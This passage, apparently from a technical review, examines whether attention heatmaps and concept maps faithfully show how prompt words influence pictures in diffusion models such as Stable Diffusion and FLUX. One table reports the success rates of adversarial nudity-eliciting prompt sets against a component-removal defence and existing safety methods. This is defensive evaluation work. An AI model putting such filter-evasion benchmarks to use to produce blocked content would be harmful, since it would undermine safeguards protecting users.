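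Raw attention weights did worst on both tests. Multiplying by the length of the value vector helped, and dividing by the length of the layer's output helped slightly more. Using the absolute values of the shares worked best at every removal rate. The main results don't include removing sinks, because deleting them damages the model disproportionately and would distort the comparison.

This is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with human annotations, because it measures what the model does without the tokens. But the test favours measures based on value vectors, since it removes tokens by setting those vectors to zero. Deleting the words from the text would be a more independent check. The scores also rank tokens by their average effect on later positions, so they don't test whether a measure finds the right area of a picture for one word.

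### From the layer's output to the picture

None of these measures tracks a contribution after it leaves the attention layer. Its effect from there depends first on the features it is added to. In the example, the layer adds an output of length 0.308, which is about a tenth of the features' size if they have a length of 3 at that position, but about a thousandth if they have a length of 300. "Cat" has a share of 0.948 in both cases, so a heatmap of shares could be bright where the layer barely changed the features.

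*One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by denoising, shows mathematically why putting most of the attention on tokens with short value vectors leaves the features nearly unchanged. The length of a head's output can't exceed the weighted average of the value vectors' lengths:

$$\|o_i\| \le \sum_j A_{ij}\|v_j\|$$

Kobayashi and colleagues' results for [SEP] fit this account. Cunningham and Muça Cirone disagree that sinks are merely passive. They found that the first token's value vectors point against those of other tokens, so attention to it can suppress what the others add. It is uncertain which description fits the start token in an image model. Li, Yang and colleagues measured small losses after zeroing sinks' value vectors, but this doesn't settle the question.

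Later layers can change the effect again by spreading it to other positions through self-attention, and they might also amplify one direction in the features while ignoring another. In the example, "red" and "blue" cancel before any later layer can respond to them. But if the two contributions came from different layers, the layers in between could respond to "red" before "blue" cancelled it. Comparing the size of each contribution with that of the existing features corrects for scale but can't predict these effects. Kobayashi and colleagues left the extension from attention to the whole network for future work.

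Classifier-free guidance, which the language models in these studies don't use, amplifies only the difference between the predictions made with the prompt and with an empty prompt. Both prompts contain a start token with the same value vector. Any effect that this token has in both runs isn't amplified, however large its contribution is in the run with the prompt.

### Output-value circuits

The direction of the projected value vector determines what kind of change a token makes. *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Bae, Jo and colleagues, 2026) studies these directions in Stable Diffusion. It divides each head into a query-key circuit, which computes the attention weights, and an output-value circuit, which turns text vectors into image features. The output-value circuit is the matrix $W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}$, which also produces $f_j$.

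They break this matrix into simpler parts with singular value decomposition, which rewrites it as a sum of components:

$$W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)} = \sum_r \sigma_r\, b_r a_r^\top, \qquad f_j^{(h)} = \sum_r \sigma_r\,(a_r \cdot e_j)\, b_r$$

Each component measures how much of the token's vector $e_j$ lies along a direction $a_r$ in the text space, multiplies the result by a fixed strength $\sigma_r$, and adds that amount along a direction $b_r$ in the image features. To find the components for a concept such as Van Gogh's style, Bae and colleagues did the following:

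1. Encode two prompts, such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style", and average the token vectors within each.
2. For every component in every head, calculate how much its response differs between the two averages.
3. Rank the components by the size of that difference and keep a chosen percentage from the top.
4. Multiply the selected components by a number α during generation. Setting α to 0 removes them, and values above 1 strengthen them.

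Removing the top 15% to 20% of components made the concept disappear from the pictures, while removing more than 30% could damage the picture as a whole. Bae and colleagues also did the reverse, setting all but the selected components to zero. For artists' styles, the model produced stylistic patterns without the scene, and for neon light, it produced glowing outlines. For nudity, it still produced whole human figures, which suggests that components for content are harder to separate from the rest of the picture than components for style.

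The sets of components for different concepts overlapped only partly, though those for Van Gogh and Monet overlapped more. A concept's components included both strong and weak ones, so choosing only those with the largest $\sigma_r$ would miss some.

Their largest test used prompts designed to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce nudity. They removed the top 20% of components for that concept and used an automatic detector to count the prompts that still succeeded. The table compares the result with those of two existing methods for blocking concepts, RECE, which edits the model's weights with a direct formula, and SLD-Strong, which steers the model away from unsafe content during generation. Lower percentages are better.

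| Set of prompts | Original model | Components removed | RECE | SLD-Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell (K16) | 97.89% | 41.05% | 10.53% | 18.95% |
| I2P | 25.03% | 4.24% | 4.24% | 2.33% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 68.10% | 17.60% | 25.00% | 7.70% |
| P4D | 69.76% | 18.54% | 21.46% | 11.71% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 50.70% | 8.45% | 9.15% | 7.04% |

Removing the components reduced nudity on every set, though SLD-Strong always reduced it more. The large drop matters more than the ranking for understanding the model, because it is good evidence that these components help produce the concept. A comparison with removing the same number of randomly chosen components would strengthen this evidence.

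The intervention changes how a layer turns text into image features, but not its formula for the attention weights. Once the first altered layer has changed the image features, however, later layers compute different queries and therefore different weights. Removing the components while holding the maps at their original values, as in the shovel experiment, would show how much of the effect comes through the value vectors alone.

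This analysis doesn't produce heatmaps for individual words, because its first step averages all the tokens in a prompt. It shows what the model can add to a picture, but the location has to come from the attention weights. The heatmap for "rusty", by contrast, shows an area but contains no information about the material.

### Whether value-weighted heatmaps work for images

No published study appears to have tested the faithfulness of value-weighted or norm-weighted heatmaps on an image generator. Recent heatmap methods still combine attention weights. Park and colleagues select heads relevant to a concept, then average those heads' weights. Xiao and Legrady separate the steps but build each heatmap from weights alone. Some methods for joint-attention models compare output vectors with each other. This uses the value vectors but doesn't weight the maps by those vectors' lengths.

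*Seg4Diff* is the nearest case. It uses value vectors to help choose a layer in Stable Diffusion 3. It measured the average length of the value vectors for text and image tokens on 50 prompts. In some layers, especially the ninth, the text vectors were much longer than the image vectors, which suggests that the prompt might have a strong influence there. These lengths don't account for attention weights, so they don't measure what each token added.

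*Seg4Diff* then tested the choice of layers by blurring the attention from image positions to text tokens and regenerating the pictures. Blurring caused clear mismatches between the picture and the prompt in the layers picked out by the earlier analysis, but made little difference in others. Blurring smooths out where a token gets its weight, so this is evidence that the spatial pattern of the weights matters in those layers. The study shows the effect in example pictures. Its heatmaps average the weights over heads, without the value vectors.

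The language results give reason to expect some improvement from value weighting, but they can't show how large it would be. There, weighting mattered most for comparing tokens, such as a word and a separator. In a U-Net, weighting one word's heatmap changes only how the heads and layers are mixed, so the plain and weighted heatmaps could be nearly identical for many words.

A useful test would start with words whose plain and value-weighted heatmaps disagree. For "hat", an experimenter could remove the word's contribution vectors from the area that only the plain heatmap marks and, in a separate run with the same seed, from an equally large area that only the weighted heatmap marks. If the second removal consistently changed the picture more, the weighted heatmap would be the better guide to the word's direct influence.

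## Making maps from attention outputs in diffusion transformers

ConceptAttention makes maps for joint-attention models from attention outputs instead of attention weights. It compares an attention layer's output at each image position with an output vector for a chosen word, which doesn't have to be in the prompt. The resulting maps often outline objects better than maps of attention weights do. For a picture generated from "A man with flowers", Helbling and colleagues show maps for "suit" and "face" beside the one for "flowers". Because "suit" wasn't in the prompt, its map can't show what the word did to the picture. The method computes the map for "flowers" in the same way, so that map doesn't by itself show the word's effect either.

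### How ConceptAttention makes a map

The method passes extra words, called concepts, through the model while it processes an image. Each concept has to be a single token.

1. Encode each concept with T5, one of the model's text encoders, to get a starting vector *c*.
2. In each joint-attention layer, compute the concept's query, key and value with the matrices that the layer uses for the prompt.
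3. Let the concepts attend to the image positions and to each other. The image positions and prompt tokens ignore the concepts, so the picture stays as it would be without them.
4. Update each concept vector with the rest of the layer and pass it to the next layer.
5. Take the dot product of the output vector at each image position with each concept's output vector, then apply a softmax over the concepts.
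6. Average the maps over a chosen set of layers.

Write *I* for the image, *T* for the prompt and *C* for the concepts. Leaving out the heads and the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$, the attention in step 3 is:

$$o_C = \mathrm{softmax}\big(Q_C\,[K_I;K_C]^\top\big)\,[V_I;V_C]$$

$$[o_I;o_T] = \mathrm{softmax}\big([Q_I;Q_T]\,[K_I;K_T]^\top\big)\,[V_I;V_T]$$

The second line contains no *C*, which is why the concepts can't affect the picture. The value of the map for concept *c* at position *i* is then:

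$$\phi_{ic} = \frac{\exp(o_i \cdot o_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(o_i \cdot o_{c'})}$$

Step 4 updates the concept vector twice:

$$c \leftarrow c + \alpha_1 P o_c, \qquad c \leftarrow c + \alpha_2\,\mathrm{MLP}\big((1+\gamma)\,\mathrm{norm}(c) + \beta\big)$$

*P* and MLP are the output projection and small network that the layer uses for prompt tokens. The layer computes α, β and γ from the denoising step and a single CLIP vector for the whole prompt. It adjusts the image features in a similar way, so the prompt also affects the picture through a route that bypasses attention and that no attention map includes.

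Helbling and colleagues used FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX distilled to need very few steps. They took their maps from the last 10 of the blocks with separate weights for text and image, which they count as 18 and other papers count as 19. They did not use FLUX's 38 later blocks. Among single layers, the deeper ones located objects better. Noise levels in the middle of the schedule worked best, so they used timestep 500 of 1,000.

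### Why a U-Net can't supply these maps

Helbling and colleagues say that U-Nets can't produce concept vectors like these. In a U-Net's cross-attention, the text supplies keys and values but no queries, so the layer doesn't update the words with information from the image. A word therefore has no output vector to compare with the image's output vectors.

One could still compare an image position's output with a word's value vector, since both are in the same space. But that value vector would be the same for every picture, and Helbling and colleagues' results suggest that concepts need information from the picture. When they stopped the concepts from attending to the image, the mIoU on one dataset fell from 71.04 to 34.85 out of 100. It was 61.96 when the concepts could attend to the image but not to each other.

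U-Nets can produce maps for words outside the prompt, though. Their text vectors don't change between layers, so researchers can compute attention weights for any extra word without changing the image, as Park and colleagues did when they scored heads for concepts. In a joint-attention model, adding a word to the text sequence would change the image. ConceptAttention avoids this by keeping the concepts separate from that sequence.

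### How well the maps locate objects

Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on real photographs with hand-labelled objects. They converted each photograph to a latent image, added noise and passed it through FLUX. One of the datasets, ImageNet-Segmentation, has 4,276 photographs, most with one main object. From Pascal VOC, they used 930 photographs containing a single class of object, and a set of 1,449 that can contain several classes.

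For photographs with one class, the researchers gave the method the correct class name and a fixed list of background words such as "grass" and "sky", then marked every position that scored above the map's mean. For photographs with several classes, they labelled each position with the highest-scoring concept. The table also gives mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a map ranks the object's pixels above the rest and doesn't rely on a single threshold. All scores are out of 100.

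| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation, mIoU | ImageNet-Segmentation, mAP | VOC one class, mIoU | VOC one class, mAP | VOC several classes, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1-schnell | 71.04 | 90.45 | 76.45 | 90.19 | 51.39 |
| Raw attention weights | FLUX.1-schnell | 59.90 | 87.23 | 54.77 | 89.08 | 27.04 |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.56 | 88.79 | 55.95 | 88.34 | 10.97 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.62 | 78.01 | 45.01 | 83.04 | – |
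| DINO attention | DINO | 69.44 | 86.12 | 64.33 | 88.90 | – |
| TransInterp | CLIP | 61.95 | 86.03 | 57.08 | 86.74 | – |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.50 | 81.61 | 56.24 | 84.79 | 38.10 |

Five other methods based on CLIP had a lower mIoU than TransInterp on both single-class datasets. ConceptAttention came first on every measure, but its lead over raw weights varied widely between them. On the single-class Pascal VOC photographs, it led by 21.68 points in mIoU but only 1.11 in mAP. The raw weights ranked the pixels almost as well, so much of their poor mIoU probably comes from thresholding the map at its mean.

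DINO, an image model that receives no words, came within two points of ConceptAttention's mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation. Evidently, a method can find the main object in a photograph without knowing which word it illustrates. ConceptAttention's lead is clearer on the set with several classes, which is a harder test because the method has to tell one word's area from another's. DAAM's very low score may be partly due to comparing the heatmaps of different words, whose overall brightness can differ for reasons unrelated to the picture.

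### Outputs compared with raw weights

In the most useful experiment for judging the method, Helbling and colleagues compared three kinds of internal vector in the same model on ImageNet-Segmentation. They scored each image position against each concept using queries and keys (as raw attention weights do), value vectors, or output vectors, with and without a softmax at each position.

| What the dot product compares | Softmax | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
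|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | no | 66.59 | 49.91 | 73.17 |
| Queries and keys | yes | 74.92 | 59.90 | 87.23 |
| Value vectors | no | 45.93 | 29.81 | 65.79 |
| Value vectors | yes | 45.78 | 29.68 | 39.61 |
| Output vectors | no | 78.75 | 64.95 | 88.39 |
| Output vectors | yes | 83.07 | 71.04 | 90.45 |

Output vectors did best with or without the softmax. An output is an average of value vectors weighted by attention, and the value vectors themselves did poorly, which suggests that the improvement comes from the averaging. ConceptAttention therefore still depends on attention weights, even though it doesn't plot them.

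The comparison with output vectors may understate how well raw attention weights can perform. Its raw map uses text queries and image keys, and Shin, Hwang and colleagues found that this block did worse in most layers than the block with image queries and text keys. This comparison therefore doesn't establish that output vectors would beat the second block.

*Seg4Diff* shows how well that block can perform with the right layer, which is the ninth in Stable Diffusion 3. Single heads marked parts of a bear, such as its ears or legs, and their average covered the whole animal. On Pascal VOC, the method scored an mIoU of 89.2 with Stable Diffusion 3 and 83.1 with FLUX.1-dev. The best U-Net method in the comparison scored 82.9.

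These scores can't be compared with ConceptAttention's 51.39 for several classes, because *Seg4Diff* left the background out of the evaluation and its prompt for each photograph consisted of the classes known to be in it. A fair comparison would use the same model, photographs, words and scoring rule for both methods.

### The map depends on the other concepts

The softmax in the last formula makes each concept's value at an image position depend on the other concepts listed. Suppose a position on the monkey's hat has a dot product of 2 with "hat" and 0 with "sky". With only these two concepts, the map for "hat" has a value of 0.88 there. If the user adds "cap" to the list, and it also has a dot product of 2, the value for "hat" falls to 0.47, although neither the picture nor the prompt has changed. The values at each position sum to 1 even where none of the listed words match, which is one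 reason to include background words.

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, measured this problem and proposed a correction. For every concept, they calculate the softmax with each possible selection of the other concepts and take a weighted average of the results. The weights follow the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among participants:

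$$\phi_c^{\text{SV}} = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c\}} \frac{1}{d\binom{d-1}{|S|}}\;\mathrm{softmax}_{S \cup \{c\}}(\bar z)_c$$

Here *d* is the number of concepts, and $\bar z$ contains the dot products averaged over layers. The background words stay in the softmax throughout. In the example, with "sky" as the background word, the value for "hat" would be about 0.67, the average of 0.88 without "cap" and 0.47 with it. Adding "cap" still darkens the map for "hat", but by less.

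Baniecki and colleagues tested FLUX.1-schnell with all the Pascal VOC classes listed at once, and with the same number of classes from MS COCO, another set of labelled photographs. Scores are again out of 100.

| Photographs | ConceptAttention, mIoU | Shapley average, mIoU | ConceptAttention, mAP | Shapley average, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, one concept | 64.5 | 76.8 | 87.8 | 90.8 |
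| Pascal VOC, several concepts | 47.6 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 66.3 |
| MS COCO, one concept | 65.6 | 72.0 | 89.9 | 90.9 |
| MS COCO, several concepts | 35.0 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 43.9 |

The correction helped in every case, but some of the gain may come from another change. Baniecki and colleagues average the dot products before the softmax, whereas Helbling and colleagues average the maps after it. The correction can't remove all dependence on the list, because concepts attend to one another inside the model. Including "cap" in the list changes the vector for "hat", and Baniecki and colleagues reuse vectors computed with the full list.

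Anyone publishing a concept map should therefore print the complete list of concepts beside it, including any background words.

### Resemblance and cause

A bright area in a concept map means that the image features there resemble the concept vector more than they resemble the other concepts' vectors. To see how little this reveals about the prompt, split the output at an image position into what it takes from the image and what it takes from the text:

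$$o_i \cdot o_c = \sum_{k \in I} A_{ik}\,(v_k \cdot o_c) + \sum_{j \in T} A_{ij}\,(v_j \cdot o_c)$$

If the prompt contains "hat", only one term in the second sum comes directly from that word's value vector, and the map adds that term to all the others. In Qwen-Image, only a small share of the image positions' attention goes to the prompt's words. If the split is similar in the model being mapped, the first sum could account for most of a bright area. That sum can contain the effects of "hat" from earlier layers and steps, but also those of other words and the initial noise.

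The concept vector also takes in information from the picture before the comparison. If "hat" attends to a few positions on the hat, its output will resemble the outputs at other positions with similar content. This probably helps the map cover the whole object, but the same thing would happen if the hat had come from the initial noise.

The tests on photographs also can't show whether a prompt word causes an object to appear, because FLUX didn't generate those photographs. High scores show that FLUX represents the dogs and cars in them in a form we can locate with a dot product, which is the same kind of result as a good segmentation score for any other model.

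*Seg4Diff* found that object-shaped maps can appear without any words. It filled the whole text input of Stable Diffusion 3 with padding tokens and plotted the attention each one received. Different padding tokens marked different objects or parts of objects. On six datasets, their mIoU ranged from 24.2 to 54.9, although the evaluation used the correct outlines to choose the best-matching map for each object. Joint attention lets padding tokens take in information from the image, but their maps still show that a text token can outline an object when no word in the input refers to it.

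*MMDiff* (Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht, 2026) trains small networks to predict object outlines and depth from the internal features of FLUX.1-dev, with concept maps as additional input. For depth, the concepts are "near" and "far". These words needn't be in the prompt, so a map for "far" can match distant hills without the word having caused them to appear.

The maps contain useful information. Adding concept maps to features from one timestep raised the mIoU on Pascal VOC from 50.20 to 63.77, while adding cross-attention maps raised it to 58.31. However, Akarken and colleagues averaged the cross-attention maps over every token in the prompt, including articles and punctuation. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a concept map is better than the cross-attention map for the relevant word.

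ConceptAttention seems well suited to studying what a model represents because it uses the model's own features and learned matrices, needs no training and leaves the image unchanged. Its maps come from attention output vectors, so they also reflect the value vectors, which raw attention weights don't include. The concepts don't compete with padding tokens for attention, though any attention sinks in the model still affect the image features.

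These are advantages for finding things in a picture, including things that weren't in the prompt. For example, someone could map "hat" in pictures made from prompts without hats to see how often the model adds them and where. Helbling and colleagues describe the maps in their public demo as showing the "location and intensity" of concepts. "Location" is a fair description, but "intensity" needs more care because the values depend on the list of concepts.

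The approach has also spread to video. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version of their paper, Helbling and colleagues add that their method works for video generation. In *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps*, Jun, Kang and colleagues (2026) look for features that show which object moves and when. For each frame, their method, GramCol, draws a map of any word, including words for motion. A map that follows a running dog through the frames would show where the running occurs, but not whether the word "running" in the prompt caused it.

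### Interventions in joint-attention models

No published study appears to have used interventions to check whether ConceptAttention's maps show what a prompt word changed. But researchers have intervened on the same kinds of model, and their experiments show what such a check would involve.

*DifFRACT* (2026) changes internal features of FLUX.1-schnell using 32 transcoders, small networks that re-express part of the model's computation as separate features. It multiplies one feature's activation by a chosen number at every position and, in most experiments, at every step. A number between 0 and 1 weakens the feature, and a negative number reverses its contribution. For ten of these experiments, people compared pictures made from the same seed with and without the change. They answered a question fixed in advance, not knowing which picture had been made with the change.

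Three people labelled the pictures in five of the experiments. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was between 0.71 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The other five experiments had one human rater each. The tested features came from an exploratory search of about 2,000, so the experiments don't show how often a randomly chosen feature would have a clear effect. But blind comparison with a fixed seed can test whether a feature causes a change in the picture, which a segmentation score can't.

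*Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) studies how FLUX.2 generates images from both text and a reference picture. One intervention, attention knockout, stops either the text tokens or the image tokens from attending to the reference picture, which shows what the result loses when that possible route for information is closed. Another takes the text vectors from partway through the network and uses them as the text input for a new picture with an otherwise empty prompt. ConceptAttention never uses its concept vectors in a way that could affect a picture.

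*Seg4Diff* instead trained the maps themselves, by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3 on 10,000 images with an extra objective that pushed the ninth layer's attention maps towards the correct object outlines. On MS COCO captions, a CLIP measure of how well pictures match their prompts rose from 26.06 to 26.23. This small gain is compatible with the maps influencing the picture, but the reported comparison is with the original model, so some of the gain may come from the additional training on those images. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on the same images without the extra objective would show how much the maps contributed.

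ConceptAttention could help measure the effect of an intervention, such as a change to the prompt. Because its concepts are separate from the prompt, it can map "flowers" in a picture generated from "A man with flowers" and in another generated from "A man" with the same seed. If the bright area disappears from the second map, the change to the prompt removed the flowers. The evidence of cause would come from comparing the two pictures, and the maps would show where to look.

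## Comparing the heatmap with the visible image

Researchers usually check a heatmap by seeing whether it matches the picture, as Tang and colleagues did for DAAM with hand-drawn outlines and human ratings. Park and colleagues also used overlap with outlines to judge their selected heads, and Helbling and colleagues used it to judge ConceptAttention, so the limits of this measure apply to those scores too.

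### Overlap with hand-drawn outlines

Tang and colleagues generated two sets of 100 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0. The prompts for one set were MS COCO captions. For the other set, they randomly swapped nouns between captions, which produced scenes the model was unlikely to have seen in training. Two annotators traced every object in each picture that matched a countable noun in the prompt, and the researchers compared these outlines with DAAM's black-and-white heatmaps.

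The table gives mIoU out of 100 for the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels and for all the traced nouns. DAAM's threshold τ is 0.4.

| Method | COCO captions, 80 kinds | COCO captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 kinds | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| CLIPSeg | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| Mask R-CNN | 82.9 | 32.1 | 76.4 | 31.2 |
| STEGO | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
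| Marking the whole picture | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |

Mask R-CNN learned to segment from COCO's labels, so it does well on the 80 kinds of object they cover and badly on everything else. CLIPSeg also learned from labelled outlines but accepts any noun. STEGO learned without labels to group the parts of a picture. The last row is a baseline that marks every pixel. Its score equals the traced object's share of the picture, which averaged about a fifth.

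Tang and colleagues used 500 pictures per set in the version they published in 2023. On the COCO captions, DAAM scored 62.8 and 58.8, and CLIPSeg scored 74.2 and 67.0. These results are much the same as those from the smaller sample, except that STEGO scored slightly higher than DAAM on all nouns (61.3 against 58.8).

mIoU is better read as a measure of how well a method finds objects than of how well a heatmap shows a word's influence. CLIPSeg had a higher mIoU than DAAM even though it had no access to Stable Diffusion's internal workings. If mIoU measured a word's influence, CLIPSeg would be a better guide to what happened inside Stable Diffusion than the model's own attention weights.

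The test also leaves out objects that the prompt names but the image lacks, where a reader might most want an explanation. The annotators traced only the named objects they could see, so a heatmap for "hat" in a picture without a hat had no effect on the score.

### Why overlap doesn't establish influence

Scoring a heatmap against an object's outline can penalise it for correctly showing a word's influence. Suppose a hat covers 10% of a picture, and removing "hat" from the prompt would also change another 10%, such as the fur around it and the shadow on the monkey's face. A heatmap that marked exactly the pixels the word had changed would overlap the outline on 10% of the picture, out of the 20% they cover together, so its score would be 0.5. A heatmap that marked only the hat would score a perfect 1 but miss half of the pixels the word had changed. Words do affect pixels outside their objects.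 For example, changing the shovel from rusty to wooden also turned the shed wooden.

In an experiment described in the next section, attention maps were better than a measure based on information theory at outlining objects but worse at predicting the effects of edits.

Overlap can also be high for a word that had no influence on the picture. *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models* (Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso et al., 2024) describes a way to make heatmaps for words that weren't used to generate the picture. The method takes the image queries from the run that generates the picture and the keys from a second prompt, which doesn't affect the picture. It adds up the resulting maps as DAAM does, so using the same prompt twice gives an ordinary DAAM heatmap. In one example, the model generated a picture from "monkey with hat walking",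 and the second prompt was "mouth". The heatmap highlighted the monkey's mouth, even though the word "mouth" had no effect on the picture.

They then improved the overlap by changing only the token. For each kind of object, they generated one picture and marked the object in it by hand. They adjusted the vector for the object's name by gradient descent until its heatmap fitted the mark. They used the resulting tokens on new pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, with their own method and existing ones. With the best-performing method, mIoU rose from 52.1 to 86.6. The adjusted tokens played no part in generating those pictures, so the large gain can't reflect a better account of what the prompt did.

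Other segmentation methods also separate the prompt that makes a picture from the words that label it. *Dataset Diffusion* (2023) generates a picture from a full prompt but extracts its maps with a second prompt that contains only the names of the objects. *FA-Seg* (2025) works on existing pictures, using one prompt to guide Stable Diffusion as it reconstructs the picture and another to list all the objects that might be in it. *Diffuse, Attend, and Segment* (2023) divides a picture into regions without a prompt and needs a caption only to name the regions.

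Together, the results of these methods are strong evidence that Stable Diffusion's image features already separate objects from their surroundings, and that a suitable key is enough to locate an object. In a generated picture, words from the original prompt helped form those features. The mouth is presumably there because of "monkey", but neither the heatmap for "mouth" nor a heatmap for "monkey" that covers the monkey can establish that.

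### What good overlap does support

Comparing heatmaps with the outlines is still a useful test, because DAAM could have failed it. If an object covers a fifth of the picture and a heatmap marks the same number of pixels at random, the expected score is about 0.04 / 0.36, or 11 out of 100. DAAM scored around 60, including on the prompts with swapped nouns, so its heatmaps don't depend on familiar scenes. The heatmaps are therefore not meaningless for visible, countable nouns. Tang and colleagues describe their goal in the 2023 version as proving "sanity, not state of the art", and the results support that.

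However, random pixels are an easy baseline to beat. In a separate analysis of 1,000 COCO captions, Tang and colleagues compared the heatmaps of different words in the same prompt. Even for pairs of words with no grammatical relation, the marked areas overlapped with an mIoU of 47.5. Some of this overlap comes from articles and punctuation, whose heatmaps spread widely. Nouns joined by "and" overlapped less, at 38.2. Still, heatmaps that overlap this much may partly be marking whatever is prominent in the picture.

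A harder test would score the heatmap for "monkey" against the outline of the hat. If that heatmap matched the outline nearly as well as the heatmap for "hat" did, the overlap would be poor evidence that either heatmap is specific to its word. A large difference between the two scores would strengthen the location claim considerably.

The existing results are already useful to someone who needs to locate an object that is clearly in the picture. They suggest that a DAAM heatmap will usually show roughly where the object is, but that a dedicated segmentation model will usually be more accurate.

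### Ratings for words without outlines

Tang and colleagues collected ratings for 2,800 word-prompt pairs, 200 for each of 14 parts of speech. Three people rated each heatmap on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent". They could also answer that the picture was too poor or the word too abstract to judge.

If any of the three raters found a word too abstract, Tang and colleagues dropped that pair. Only six parts of speech had enough ratings left: nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numerals. They took the median of the three ratings for each pair, and the averages for each part of speech ranged from 3.4 to 4.2, where 3 is "fair" and 4 is "good". Adverbs and numerals were closer to "fair", and the others were close to "good" or slightly above it. More than 80% of the ratings for adverbs and numerals were "fair" or better, as were more than 90% of those for the rest.

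The filter was reasonable, since nobody can say where "the" should be in a picture. But DAAM produces heatmaps for "the" just as it does for "hat", and the ratings provide no evidence for heatmaps of articles, prepositions or punctuation.

Tang and colleagues expected the objection that several heatmaps could suit the same word. They accept that the heatmap for "quickly" might also explain "running", but say they aimed to show that the heatmaps were plausible, not to compare their quality. They argue that without the ratings, the heatmaps for words like "running" could have been "meaningless blotches".

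The ratings count against that possibility, but the study had no wrong heatmap for comparison. Some raters could have been given the heatmap for another word from the same prompt, with "running" still marked as the word to judge. If they had rated it almost as highly, the original ratings would mostly show that people accept any highlighting on the main subject. Clearly lower ratings would show that the heatmaps fit their own words.

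### Heatmaps for objects that are missing

When the model leaves out an object, the heatmap for its word can't correctly show where the object is. Chefer and colleagues call this omission "catastrophic neglect" and show a picture that should have contained a cat and a frog but has no frog. The map for "cat" covers the cat, while the map for "frog" highlights irrelevant areas. Chefer and colleagues conclude that such maps aren't viable explanations because they are "misleading and inaccurate".

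The map is wrong about location, but it may still be right about influence, because a word can change a picture without producing its object. For example, "frog" might have made the cat greener or put it beside a pond. To find out, one would have to generate the picture again without the word.

DAAM's black-and-white version makes the problem worse, because its relative threshold marks an area even for a missing frog.

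High attention doesn't guarantee a complete object either. Chefer and colleagues found that a single bright position can come from a part or silhouette that resembles the subject, so their method, Attend-and-Excite, smooths each map before finding its highest value.

With Attend-and-Excite, the picture contains both animals and the maps cover them. Chefer and colleagues say the maps can now be considered a faithful explanation, by which they mean that the maps show where the subjects are. Faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense would require evidence about how the model produced the frog. The match between the maps and the picture is also less surprising than it looks, because Attend-and-Excite changes the picture specifically to raise each subject's highest attention value.

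### Predicting failures from overlapping maps

Heatmaps that poorly explain a failed picture may still help predict the failure. Tang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra". Half the prompts paired nouns from the same category, such as two wild animals, and half from different categories, such as a cake and a bus. For each picture, three people picked the objects they saw from a list of 28, and the picture counted as correct if it showed both objects named in the prompt.

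The model drew both objects in 52% of the pictures when the two nouns came from the same category and in 61% when they came from different categories. The nouns' heatmaps also overlapped more when the category was the same, with an mIoU of 46.7 compared with 22.9. Accuracy was between 71.7% and 77.5% when the overlap was low (up to 0.4), but between 9.8% and 36% when it was high (0.6 or more).

The difference is large, and overlap was higher in failed pictures whether or not the nouns shared a category. When two heatmaps cover the same animal, a reader has good reason to suspect that the model has left something out.

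But the overlap may result from the failure, because DAAM's sum includes late steps, when the picture already had its final layout. If the model had drawn only a giraffe, the giraffe's features would probably match "zebra" better than the sky's would. Both heatmaps would then cover the giraffe because there was no zebra to attend to.

### Predicting failures from early maps

Maps from the start of generation avoid part of this problem. Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, studied prompts in which one concept crowds out another. For "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", Stable Diffusion reliably draws the castle but rarely the coaster. To measure this, they asked a vision-language model five yes-or-no questions about each concept in a picture. With $C_1$ "yes" answers for the dominant concept and $C_2$ for the other, the score is:

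$$\text{dominance} = \frac{C_1\,(5 - C_2)}{25} \times 100$$

A picture with an obvious castle and no coaster scores 100, and one that clearly shows both scores 0. Jeong and Lee collected 300 prompts for which at least seven out of ten pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored above 36. They compared these with 300 prompts whose two concepts usually both appear.

The imbalance was already visible at the first denoising step. In three of the U-Net's low-resolution layers, the dominant concept received more attention than any other word for 84% of the 300 prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 54% in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The picture is almost pure noise at that point, so the high weights can't be a response to a castle that has formed.

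Strong early attention to a word did not guarantee that the object would appear, though. In one case, "pouch" received strong attention in the middle block at the first step, but over the next ten steps other words overtook it at most of the positions where it had been the strongest word, and the picture had no pouch.

Concentrated attention is only a moderately good practical detector of dominance prompts. Jeong and Lee measured how strongly attention concentrated on one word and flagged prompts above a threshold. This caught 65% of the dominance prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but also flagged 25% of the balanced ones. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the figures were 67% and 35%. They chose the layers and thresholds on these same prompts, so the detector might do worse on new ones. It may also be responding partly to famous names, since the dominance prompts contain famous artists, landmarks and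 characters, while the balanced prompts describe common subjects.

In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the quality of the finished picture from early cross-attention maps. They measured quality with ImageReward, an automatic score meant to reflect human preferences. They trained the network on 15,000 prompts and tested it on 5,000 others, with 25 denoising steps per picture. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

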